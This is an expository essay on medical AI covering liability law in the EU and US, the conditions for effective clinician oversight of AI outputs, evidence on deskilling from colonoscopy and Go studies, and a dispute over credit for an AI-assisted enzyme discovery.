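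### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI's advice may also consider how a court would judge the decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect her in a similar way. Doctors who follow unusual advice from an AI may therefore face less risk before a jury than lawyers had feared.

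Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested a case much like the dismissed flag in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and about 73% did when the AI had caught it. The lung cancer case showed a similar but smaller difference. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, participants were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than when no AI was used.

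The participants seem to have treated the AI's correct answer as proof that a careful radiologist would have found the bleed. But they knew the outcome, which the radiologist did not know when she read the scan. When the researchers also told them that the AI often raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell to about half. A jury will misjudge her if it hears about the one flag she dismissed but not about the 97 false ones.

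Participants in these experiments read short written cases and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Even so, a radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow up every flag, including those she has good grounds to dismiss. That protects her but subjects patients to extra scans and biopsies.

### What the law does about the missing knowledge

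A patient who wants compensation also faces a knowledge asymmetry, because he has to prove what went wrong inside a system that even his doctor does not understand, while the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, addresses this problem directly. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

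The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it states that software is a product. It also counters Matthias's argument about machines that learn. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer generally can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control. Ignorance can still be a defence, because a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict this defence.

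Two sets of rules help with the missing knowledge:

- *Disclosure.* If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and must take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form.
- *Presumptions.* The patient normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may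 then try to rebut the presumption.

These rules would help the patient in the dropped-suspicion case, though he might still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a classifier that finds 90 tumours out of 100 may meet that standard even though it missed his tumour. He would have a stronger case if the disclosed evidence showed the classifier performed much worse than advertised on patients like him.

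They would not help the patient whose flag was dismissed. The classifier worked, so he has no claim against its manufacturer and has to sue the radiologist or the hospital for negligence under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new help with evidence therefore applies to claims against manufacturers but not to claims against the professionals who use their products. This difference could lead injured patients to sue the manufacturer when the classifier was wrong, while patients injured by a doctor's mistake could be left with the older, harder route.

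A classifier put on the market before the December date stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software and has no comparable disclosure rules. If the manufacturer later modifies it substantially, the new rules apply to the modified version.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Malpractice is mainly a matter of state law, and a patient generally has to show that the doctor provided worse care than a reasonably careful doctor would have. No general rule makes it negligent in itself to follow or reject an AI's output. Claims against developers are less predictable because American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but that was an early ruling about a consumer app. Federal approval can protect the makers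 of some high-risk medical devices from state-law claims, but most AI devices reach the market by a quicker route that usually gives no such protection.

California has legislated on the responsibility gap. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor may continue to blame one another.

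In American lawsuits, each side can already demand extensive evidence from the other before trial, which reduces the need for a special disclosure rule. But a patient will ask for a classifier's records only if he knows his doctor used one.

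## Can a person oversee a system that knows more than they do?

Oversight means checking a system's work with the power to correct, reject or stop it. It is supposed to prevent harm to patients, whereas a court can award damages only after the harm has occurred. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

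A hospital reviewer may know less about a case than the AI system she oversees. The hospital would have less need for the system if she could easily work out the answer herself, but if she can't, her approval may be worth little. Checking an answer sometimes takes different knowledge from producing it, so a person can oversee a system that knows more than she does, but only for some kinds of error, and only if she has the information, time and authority to do so.

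### What a signature leaves out

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research on AI agents, notes that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that oversight was effective. The person signing also needs adequate information, time, competence and independence, and must be able to see what the system is doing and have a practical way to interrupt or correct it. Most of the studies in the review measured how well systems performed tasks, and none evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

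Older medical scores are easier to oversee. CURB-65, which estimates the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A doctor can add up the points in her head. If a patient gets a point for confusion he has had for years, she can see this and allow for it. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* that no doctor, however expert, can retrace the steps of a model that combines several hundred features. Explanation methods can show which features affected the result, but different methods may give different answers for the same model.

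Philosophers and doctors have proposed several accounts of what an overseer needs when she can't retrace a system's reasoning.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to specify what such control requires. A person whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little, so being present is not enough. They propose two necessary conditions.

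The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies gave good results, but it had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, which its score on familiar cases may not show. The hospital tool that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it fails the part of the condition about moral reasons, because it did not respond to the reason for using it, however accurately it predicted costs.

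The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink.

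They apply it to pilots, who normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots have no time to check the system's instruction then, so they have to make sure beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for most of this checking, and designers have a duty not to make it impossible or unduly difficult.

Neither condition requires the pilot to match the system's knowledge, so a knowledge asymmetry does not by itself rule out human control. But one engineer at the manufacturer could satisfy the tracing condition while the pilot, or the nurse who signs a note, understands almost nothing. The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons the system should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

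### Four conditions for medical AI

A hospital needs to know whether its own staff can oversee its own system. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (2026), van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises in plain terms:

- *Epistemic capacity:* the clinician knows enough about the system.
- *Cognitive space:* she has time to assess its outputs.
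- *Decisional authority:* she may challenge its recommendations.
- *Effective intervention:* she has a practical way to step in.

In the workplaces described earlier, the Dutch police managers lacked epistemic capacity and the breast radiologists had little cognitive space. Authority and intervention are easy to confuse, but a doctor may have full authority to reject a sepsis alert and still have no way to make the hospital fix a model that sends her false alarms every night.

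*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list of requirements, starting with causal power over the system and access to the relevant knowledge, but adds self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who meets only the other requirements may still approve cases without reading them, for example at the end of a long shift.

Both lists are conceptual. They give plausible reasons why oversight fails, but they don't show how many errors a hospital would prevent by meeting every condition.

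### Oversight asymmetry

The same reviewer may be well equipped for one task and badly equipped for the next. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, therefore examine one named person and one checking task at a time. Oversight asymmetry exists when someone has to verify and correct an AI output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. To diagnose it, a hospital compares five elements:

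1. the responsibility it has given the reviewer
2. the work that checking takes
3. her access to the records and other knowledge needed to check
4. the time she really has
5. her authority to make a problem count once she finds it

Oversight fails if a shortage in even one element stops the overseer from finding an error, correcting it, reporting it to someone who can act, or having good grounds to sign. Strength in the other elements does not make up for that shortage.

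Atiku and colleagues do not count an AI error, a complaint about workload, a disagreement between professionals or a duty to check as evidence of oversight asymmetry on its own. They also exclude heavy responsibility if the checking is manageable and the reviewer has what she needs. Someone without the final say may still be part of a sound arrangement. They cite a nurse practitioner who was sometimes the only clinician to see a patient that day but could not discharge anyone until a senior doctor had reviewed the case. This was shared oversight, because she always had someone to turn to.

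Without the rule, almost any overworked nurse could count as an example. The rule also makes the idea testable, since a hospital can find that there is no knowledge asymmetry between a particular reviewer and the AI system.

The evidence behind the idea is thin. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 public Reddit threads, with 2,848 comments and replies, mostly from forums for nurses and doctors. They had set out to study AI-drafted notes for newborns leaving hospital, but almost no thread discussed AI documentation, newborn care and discharge together. So they widened the question and compared separate conversations, 49 about discharge and only seven about AI documentation and communication. A later audit found that 15 of the 64 threads should not have been included. Atiku and colleagues did not observe any AI system in use in newborn discharge, and they present their conclusions as ideas to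 test.

The threads still usefully describe how checking can go wrong. A clinician at a rehabilitation unit could not tell whether a patient had had a seizure, because a well-written AI summary listed the patient's drugs but not the reasons for them. One physician gave up on AI note-taking because every note needed review and because the physician did the thinking while writing the note. Another clinician succeeded by always reading the AI's summary, checking it and adding what was missing, and estimated that the tool still at least halved the time the task took. Several contributors valued a tool that linked each statement to the note it came from.

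One contributor predicted that managers would use any time saved to give clinicians more cases. The same minutes would then count twice, as time saved and as time for checking. Nobody in the threads reported that this had already happened.

### A nurse and a discharge note

An invented example shows how the five elements fit together. A nurse has to sign the discharge note for a baby born seven weeks early. A language model has drafted the note from the baby's record. It contains 30 statements of fact and has three faults:

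- It gives the dose of vitamin drops as 3 ml, but the drug chart says 0.3 ml.
- It records when the feeding tube came out, but not why the team had kept it in for an extra day.
- It says that the baby feeds well from a bottle, which a day nurse wrote on Tuesday. On Wednesday night another nurse saw him tire halfway through two feeds. She told the mother but did not write it down.

The nurse would take 30 minutes to write the note herself. She takes one minute to check a statement if she has to search the record, and 20 seconds if the software links to the source. The table compares two wards.

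| Element | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | She signs for the whole note | She signs for the whole note |
| Work of checking | 30 minutes, because there are no links | 10 minutes with links, plus 5 to talk to people |
| Access to knowledge | The record only | The record, the night nurse and the mother |
| Time available | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Authority | She can edit the note | She can edit the note, delay the discharge and report repeated faults to someone who must respond |

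On the first ward, checking the full record would take as long as writing the note. The manager has already counted the writing time as saved, so the nurse has five minutes and can check five statements. If she sensibly starts with the drugs, she will probably catch the wrong dose but almost certainly miss the other two faults.

On the second ward, she has time to check all 30 statements and make a phone call, and the hospital still saves 15 minutes per note. The night nurse can tell her about the feeds and may remember why the tube stayed in. The nurse can then keep the baby in hospital until a doctor has seen him.

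The first ward has oversight asymmetry and the second does not, whether the draft on a given day is perfect or full of mistakes. The asymmetry is useful as a warning because a hospital could check for it by filling in the table before buying the software, without waiting for a baby to come to harm.

The problem in the last row may be the hardest to fix. One Reddit thread described a newborn's discharge that nurses and doctors thought unsafe. Every nurse declined to sign, so the nurse manager completed the paperwork and the baby went home. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a person can recognize and report a problem without changing the outcome.

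### Errors an overseer can catch

The nurse only had to compare two numbers to correct the dose. She did not need to know more than the language model about premature babies. Many outputs contain claims that are similarly easy to check, even if they were hard to produce. An overseer can also reject an answer that contradicts itself or could not be true, such as a discharge date before the date of birth.

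Sometimes the person overseeing the system has a fact that it lacks. The night nurse may know far less about medicine in general than the model does, but she saw that the baby was tiring. The house-price experiment found the same advantage when people had a photograph that the AI did not.

An overseer can also change something that should not affect a system's answer and check whether the answer changes. For example, a person who knows little about wolves could paste a picture of the same animal onto snow and then onto grass. If an image classifier gave two different answers, at least one would be wrong, though the test would not show what the animal was.

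Finally, a hospital can compare many of a tool's outputs with what happened to the patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes "silent deployment", in which a tool runs in the background and the hospital records its outputs without showing them to the staff who make decisions. The hospital can then learn how often the tool is wrong before anyone relies on it, as hospitals could have done with the original Epic sepsis model. However, a nurse cannot use an error rate to identify which patients the tool is missing during a shift.

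### Errors that get past the overseer

Some outputs can only be checked by someone with the same skill. When the bone-age tool disagreed with the radiologists, they could consult only the X-ray and textbook they had already used. Omissions are also hard to catch, because a reviewer who goes through a note line by line sees only what it includes. The nurse would notice the missing reason for the feeding tube only if she already suspected there was one.

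An overseer is also unlikely to catch an error that she shares with the system. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such false confirmation affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Explanations did not reduce the problem much.

Other errors get through because of how the hospital organises the work. In a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, the system acts first and staff review selected cases afterwards. If the system passes on only the cases it rates as uncertain, nobody will see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Comparing outputs with outcomes also fails to catch some errors. A missed cancer may take years to appear, and if the hospital's records are wrong, a system that repeats their errors will look accurate.

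A simple calculation shows why more time solves only part of the problem. Let c be the share of errors that the reviewer could detect with the knowledge she has access to, r the share of the output she has time to check, and d the chance that she notices a detectable error when she checks it. If errors are spread evenly:

share of errors caught = c × r × d

Suppose c is 60%, r is 50% and d is 90%. She catches 27% of the errors. If the hospital doubles her time so that she can check everything, she catches 54%. More time and care cannot take her above 60%, because she has no way to detect the other 40%. To catch those, the hospital has to raise c by giving her new evidence or a new way of checking. Formal proof and debate between AI systems are attempts to do this.

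The formula also leaves out the correct answers that an overseer rejects. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, a radiologist who dismissed every flag she could not confirm by eye would avoid 97 false alarms but miss 12 tumours that the classifier had found. Such rejections do more harm as the system gets better. The power to override therefore works best when the overseer has a duty to re-examine the case first.

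### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many AI medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, mainly the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to do five things:

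- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Two other articles set out who must supply what the overseer needs. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures that make oversight possible. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance on particular groups of people. A radiologist could learn from them, for example, that a classifier is less accurate for older patients.

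The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months might have none left to examine if a missed tumour came to light two years later.

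These duties cover three of van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions fairly well, but not the fourth, which is time. The nurse on the first ward could have excellent training and a working stop button but only five minutes. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires that an overseer have enough time, although a court or regulator might count it as part of "necessary support".

The rule on automation bias is weak because awareness of a bias does not remove it, as the trial with doctors trained in AI in Pakistan suggests. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe responsibility for reducing this bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. A provider can explain the bias in its instructions, but the hospital decides how many cases each person must review.

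The duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | AI used in employment, education or credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
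| AI in products already under EU safety law (Annex I) | Medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the Omnibus as a general pause on AI regulation. For medical devices, though, the delay leaves a gap. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the existing Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight.

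The nurse's note may fall outside these rules even after 2028. Atiku and colleagues explain that software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, but that writing clinical text is not enough to make it high-risk. A hospital could therefore be legally required to support the radiologist who checks a classifier but not, under these articles, the nurse who checks a discharge note.

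### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found evidence suggesting that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

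This could happen on the first ward. Suppose a doctor complains that the software leaves out important facts, and the hospital replies that a nurse reviews every note. That sounds reasonable and may end the discussion, even though the nurse has time to check only a sixth of each note. Without the rule, the hospital would have had to defend the software itself. And if a baby is harmed, the nurse's signature makes her an obvious person to blame.

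Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a related argument by law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who thinks current oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation.

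There are still good reasons to keep oversight rules. Reviewers catch some errors, and in a few of the experiments described earlier, they made the team better than the AI alone. Removing the nurse from the first ward would not improve the software, and the baby would go home with the wrong dose. A legal duty can also help the reviewer. If the law requires that she have the authority and support to do the job, she can cite it when her manager gives her five minutes per note. Stopping a system also usually takes less knowledge than correcting it. A nurse who can't tell which alerts are wrong may still notice that there are three times as many as last week, and ask someone to switch the tool off while they find out why.

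The first flaw Green identifies is an empirical claim, so the case for it varies from task to task. The case is strong where reviewers can't check an answer independently, and weaker where they can, such as by comparing a dose with a chart. The second flaw depends on the first, since a rule requiring oversight gives false reassurance only if the oversight doesn't work. A hospital could test its oversight by giving nurses drafts with known errors, under normal time pressure, and counting how many errors they catch.

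Article 14 already says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". The Act would come close to what Green proposes if regulators ask for results like these before they accept that a system meets the standard. If they accept a stop button and a training course as enough, his criticism will apply in full.

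## What happens to experts' own skill and standing?

A hospital that tests its reviewers with planted errors measures their current ability to catch mistakes, which may change as they work with an AI system. Deskilling is the loss of a professional ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work. It can widen the knowledge asymmetry between an expert and a system even if the system never improves.

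### How the gap can widen through use

Experts who rely on an AI system first risk losing the ability to do the task unaided. They may then get worse at judging the system's work, when checking an answer takes the same skill as producing it. A radiologist who has stopped searching for small nodules may also get worse at telling whether a spot the software has circled is a nodule or a blood vessel. She then has more reason to accept the software's answer, which gives her even less practice.

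The invented example of 10,000 scans shows why a hospital might not notice a radiologist losing skill. The radiologist finds 80 of the 100 tumours and the classifier finds 90. If someone follows up every flag, the two find 92 between them, because she catches two that the classifier misses. If her skill fell by a fifth for every kind of tumour, she would find only 64 alone, but together they would still find almost 92. If the classifier then broke down, she would miss 36 tumours instead of 20.

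Trainees may never acquire the skill. *When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) cites an article by Matt Beane on robotic surgery, which, according to the article's title, turns surgical trainees into spectators. Surgeons control those robots themselves, so the problem does not depend on AI. A trainee can lose practice whenever a senior colleague no longer needs her help.

Experience seems to protect people against a system's mistakes, as it partly did in the mammography experiment with planted errors. If the senior radiologists gained that protection by reading thousands of scans without AI, people who train with AI from their first day might not gain it, though the experiment did not test this.

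### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The main comparison covers 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three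 months after.

| Period | AI in use during the procedure | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A comment in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

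That description may be too strong. The centres chose at random which later patients had AI, but not which patients came before and after its introduction, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 27% lower after AI arrived in the raw figures, and 31% lower in a statistical model that included age and sex. The model could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

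A heavier workload is one possible cause. The study recorded 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards. If the doctors really were that much busier, they may have examined each patient less carefully.

Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate with AI, in the last row of the table, was lower than the earlier rate without it, even though many trials have found that AI increases detection. The doctors may have lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall without any deskilling.

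Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost their skill. Budzyń and colleagues cautiously suggest an effect on "behaviour". A doctor used to software marking polyps on the screen may search less actively when it is off. She could correct that habit much faster than she could relearn how to recognise an adenoma, but three months of data cannot show whether the doctors lost skill or searched less actively. According to the science news service Scimex, the researchers stress the limits of an observational study and call for more research.

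The study is therefore a good reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but only weak evidence that AI damages their skill. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors, instead of patients, to work with or without AI for several months and then compare how both groups perform without it.

Patients could benefit from AI even if the whole fall were due to deskilling. Let p be the share of colonoscopies that a hospital still does without AI. Let g be the number of points by which detection in the rest exceeds the old unaided rate. Overall detection improves if:

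g × (1 − p) > 6 × p

If the hospital does half its colonoscopies without AI, the gain from AI in the other half has to exceed 6 points to offset the loss from deskilling. If it does only a tenth without AI, a gain of 0.7 points is enough. Deskilling is therefore most dangerous where AI is available only some of the time.

### What Go players learned from stronger programs

Experts can also get better after a stronger system appears. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Players could later use programs of similar strength at home.

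*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred. If those chances were 52% and 55%, for example, the player had given up three percentage points.

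Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also departed more often from sequences seen in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it shares some of the colonoscopy study's weaknesses, but its baseline of more than six decades makes a coincidence less likely. Some players may also have memorised the openings a program plays most often, which would count as both new and good without showing deeper understanding. Even so, a player who has memorised a better opening plays better without help, which is the opposite of what the colonoscopy study found.

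The two groups used AI in different ways. Go professionals cannot consult a program during a tournament, so they must choose every move themselves. Afterwards, a program can show them within seconds which moves were mistakes. An endoscopist gets help during the task and may not find out for years that she missed an adenoma. Experts may keep or improve their skill if they continue to do the work and use the system to review it, though neither study tested that explanation. The Go players mostly taught themselves, but researchers have also tried to teach experts ideas taken directly from a program.

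Playing better did not protect Go players' standing. When the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### When a system's word counts for more than a worker's

Most writing about AI and work concerns people who lose their jobs. Malone and colleagues argue that people who keep their jobs can also be harmed if their employer stops trusting their judgement. For example, a nurse who may act only when the software agrees with her keeps her title and salary but no longer makes the decision.

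Malone and colleagues start from the claim that trust is often a rivalrous good, meaning that one party's gain is another's loss. If a doctor recommends surgery and a program recommends waiting, the patient cannot follow both, so choosing the program's advice means rejecting the doctor's. They accept that trust is not always rivalrous, since people can sometimes combine conflicting advice.

They then argue that a trustworthy expert is entitled to some trust, and that denying it damages her dignity. Making decisions and answering for them is part of what makes work meaningful. Borrowing from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, they call the damage an epistemic harm, meaning harm to someone as a person who knows things. It becomes an epistemic injustice if prejudice about her identity causes it. For example, patients might trust a program more than a female doctor but less than an equally good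 male one. Research has found that patients rate female doctors less favourably, but the comparison with AI is hypothetical.

An obvious reply is that whoever is more accurate, the expert or the AI, should be believed. A patient's interest in a correct cancer diagnosis outweighs the radiologist's interest in being believed. Malone and colleagues largely concede this for high-stakes decisions. They think the worker's interest matters more when little is at stake, as when an algorithm could choose dance music slightly better than a radio DJ.

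The reply is right about what matters most, but it does not justify always deferring to the more accurate member of a team. In the example of 10,000 scans, the classifier is more accurate overall, but when it flags a scan that the radiologist thinks is normal, she is usually right. A hospital that always believed the classifier would give her less credit than her accuracy in those cases warrants.

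Accuracy also cannot justify treating equally reliable people differently. Suppose a nurse and a doctor are each right in 90% of cases of a certain kind, and a program is right in 85%. If the hospital requires only the nurse to get the program's agreement, it gives her less credit than her record deserves. Malone and colleagues think such a rule would hurt a nurse more than a surgeon, because a surgeon's status brings other recognition.

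A worker's complaint is strongest when her employer has not compared her with the system on the decisions in dispute, or has compared only some of its staff. If the comparison is fair and the system does better, she may still lose something she valued, but it is hard to say that anyone has wronged her.

Deskilling complicates even a fair comparison between experts and AI systems. If an employer underrates a worker's judgment and bars her from making decisions, she gets less practice, and her judgment could decline until the low rating is accurate. The employer's own rule would then have helped produce the evidence for distrusting her.

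As a remedy, Malone and colleagues propose "adversarial collaboration", in which the AI looks for weaknesses in the expert's reasoning instead of making its own recommendation. The expert makes the first and final judgements, which might also keep her in practice. However, the team could miss a correct answer that the AI would have given. Malone and colleagues accept that the design would not suit some cases, such as certain decisions about cancer.

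### Who discovered the enzyme system?

An expert can also lose standing after the work is finished if the account of a joint result leaves out her contribution. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) led to a public dispute about this in September 2026. The announcement states that Claude, the company's AI model, "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

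The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and it occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases over 21 hours and picked 20 candidates for closer study. One agent noticed the repeats, counted them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim to novelty is based on the repeats and the partner gene.

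Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. The group had not published this work, but it had used Claude regularly for three years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, says that Mestre shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems. Reporters reviewed messages and other records that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. Another bioengineer confirmed that he and others in the field already knew about the systems.

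Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that information from his work might have reached the model through training. But he thought it more plausible that human knowledge and direction had played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests.

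Some evidence supports Anthropic. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the DNA sequences directly to seven of its models. The four most capable found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. In the same week, a team including Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. So an AI system can find such patterns without reading a biologist's notes. The first test would be more convincing if it used a model that Anthropic had finished training before Mestre shared his results.

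NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work. The dispute is a case of knowledge asymmetry because Anthropic can inspect its training data, prompts and session records, while Mestre can't. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts. An independent examiner with access to the training data, prompts and session records might be able to settle the dispute.

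Even if Anthropic is right on every disputed point, the phrase "Claude discovers" leaves out a good deal of human work. Anthropic's scientists chose the question, supplied five example enzymes and tested the result in a laboratory. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted on his lab's blog that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Other researchers had sequenced the viruses, and a 2021 paper had identified the enzyme in one of them. Anthropic acknowledges its scientists' direction and the earlier work on the enzyme in its account, but these details can get lost as the story spreads. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) summed up the discovery as one the AI made "mostly on its own".

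Leaving Claude out would be equally inaccurate. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN that Claude received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called a real shift. Mestre said in an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) that he would call the work AI-assisted even if Claude had reached the result independently of his group. Stating who did each step would be more informative than either label.

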